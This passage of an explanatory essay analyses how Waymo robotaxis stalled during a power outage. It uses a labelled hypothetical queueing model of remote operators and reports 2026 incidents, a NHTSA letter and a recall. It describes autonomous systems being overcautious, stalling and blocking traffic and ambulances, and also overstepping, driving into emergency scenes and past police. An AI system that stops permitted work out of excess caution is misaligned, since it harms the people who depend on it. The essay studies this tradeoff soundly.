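Waymo did not publish the number of requests or operators, so the figures in this example are invented. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car requests help about once every four hours, which makes about four requests a minute across the fleet. If six operators are on duty and each answer takes one minute on average, the operators are busy two-thirds of the time, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about nine seconds.

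Then the power fails, and each moving car asks three times as often. At first, 12 requests arrive every minute, but the operators can answer only six. A waiting car makes no new requests, so with *q* cars waiting, the queue grows each minute by about

6 − 0.012*q*.

| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 151 | 25 minutes |
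| 60 minutes | 257 | 43 minutes |

If the outage continued, the queue would level off at 500 cars, half the fleet, with a wait of 83 minutes. If the power returned after half an hour, the operators would still need more than an hour to clear the backlog. The usual staffing works because cars need help at different times, but an outage makes them all need it at once.

Real streets can make this worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. An operator may answer one car's request and find that it can't move because the car in front is still waiting. If operators handle each car separately, they can't choose the order that would clear the street fastest.

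In the example, the company could double its staff to 12, but they would be idle two-thirds of the time on a normal day. It could also have its cars send half as many requests during an outage, few enough for six operators to handle. Waymo chose to reduce the need for confirmation. It said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and was now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency response plans.

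### The case for stopping, and its limits

Stopping is often reasonable for a single car. Waiting unnecessarily delays people, but going at the wrong time could kill someone. A stationary car also adds no speed of its own to a collision, and stopping is simple enough to verify. When San Francisco asked people to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park so that they wouldn't obstruct emergency vehicles.

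Hobbs and colleagues say that ground vehicles can use rest as a backup if they stop in a safe location. The cart in front of its wall is safe once it stops because the wall doesn't move, but a car that stops in a traffic lane instead of pulling over can still be hit by other cars. On a road where cars travel at 30 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 101 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 m away, the driver will hit it at about 18 m/s.

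A stopped car can also harm people who are nowhere near it, such as a patient whose ambulance it blocks. A safety rule that covers only collisions doesn't include this harm. A better backup would clear the junction and find somewhere to park, but it would have to detect and interpret what is on the street, which takes much of the complexity that a backup is meant to avoid. An F-16 can't stop in flight, so the designers of its system had to choose a backup that keeps the aircraft moving.

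### Stalled and intruding vehicles in 2026

Robotaxis continued to stall after the outage. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a driver whose video appeared in May 2026 describes waiting 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymo cars. She filmed ten green lights before calling the police. The video shows the effect on traffic but not why the cars stopped.

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. The regulator had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It said emergency scenes were not rare cases, called the failures a "functional insufficiency" and told developers to present solutions by the end of the month. The letter names no company, but The Next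 Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the details point toward Waymo. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency officials had told regulators that cars were freezing on active roads and that driverless fleets, especially Waymo's, seemed to be getting worse.

NHTSA doesn't attribute any of these incidents to an override. Excess caution may explain why a car blocks an ambulance, but a car that drives into a fire scene has failed to detect the danger, and a more permissive monitor would not fix that failure.

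The same tension appeared in November, when Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the recall concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. California had banned the company's cars from freeways earlier that month after incidents including one in which a car tried to pass a police vehicle that was deliberately holding back traffic. Making cars more decisive at traffic lights that have lost power could reduce needless waiting, but police often direct traffic during an outage, as they did in San Francisco. A test of the new software therefore has to count both the cars that wait unnecessarily and the cars that drive on when an officer signals them to stop.
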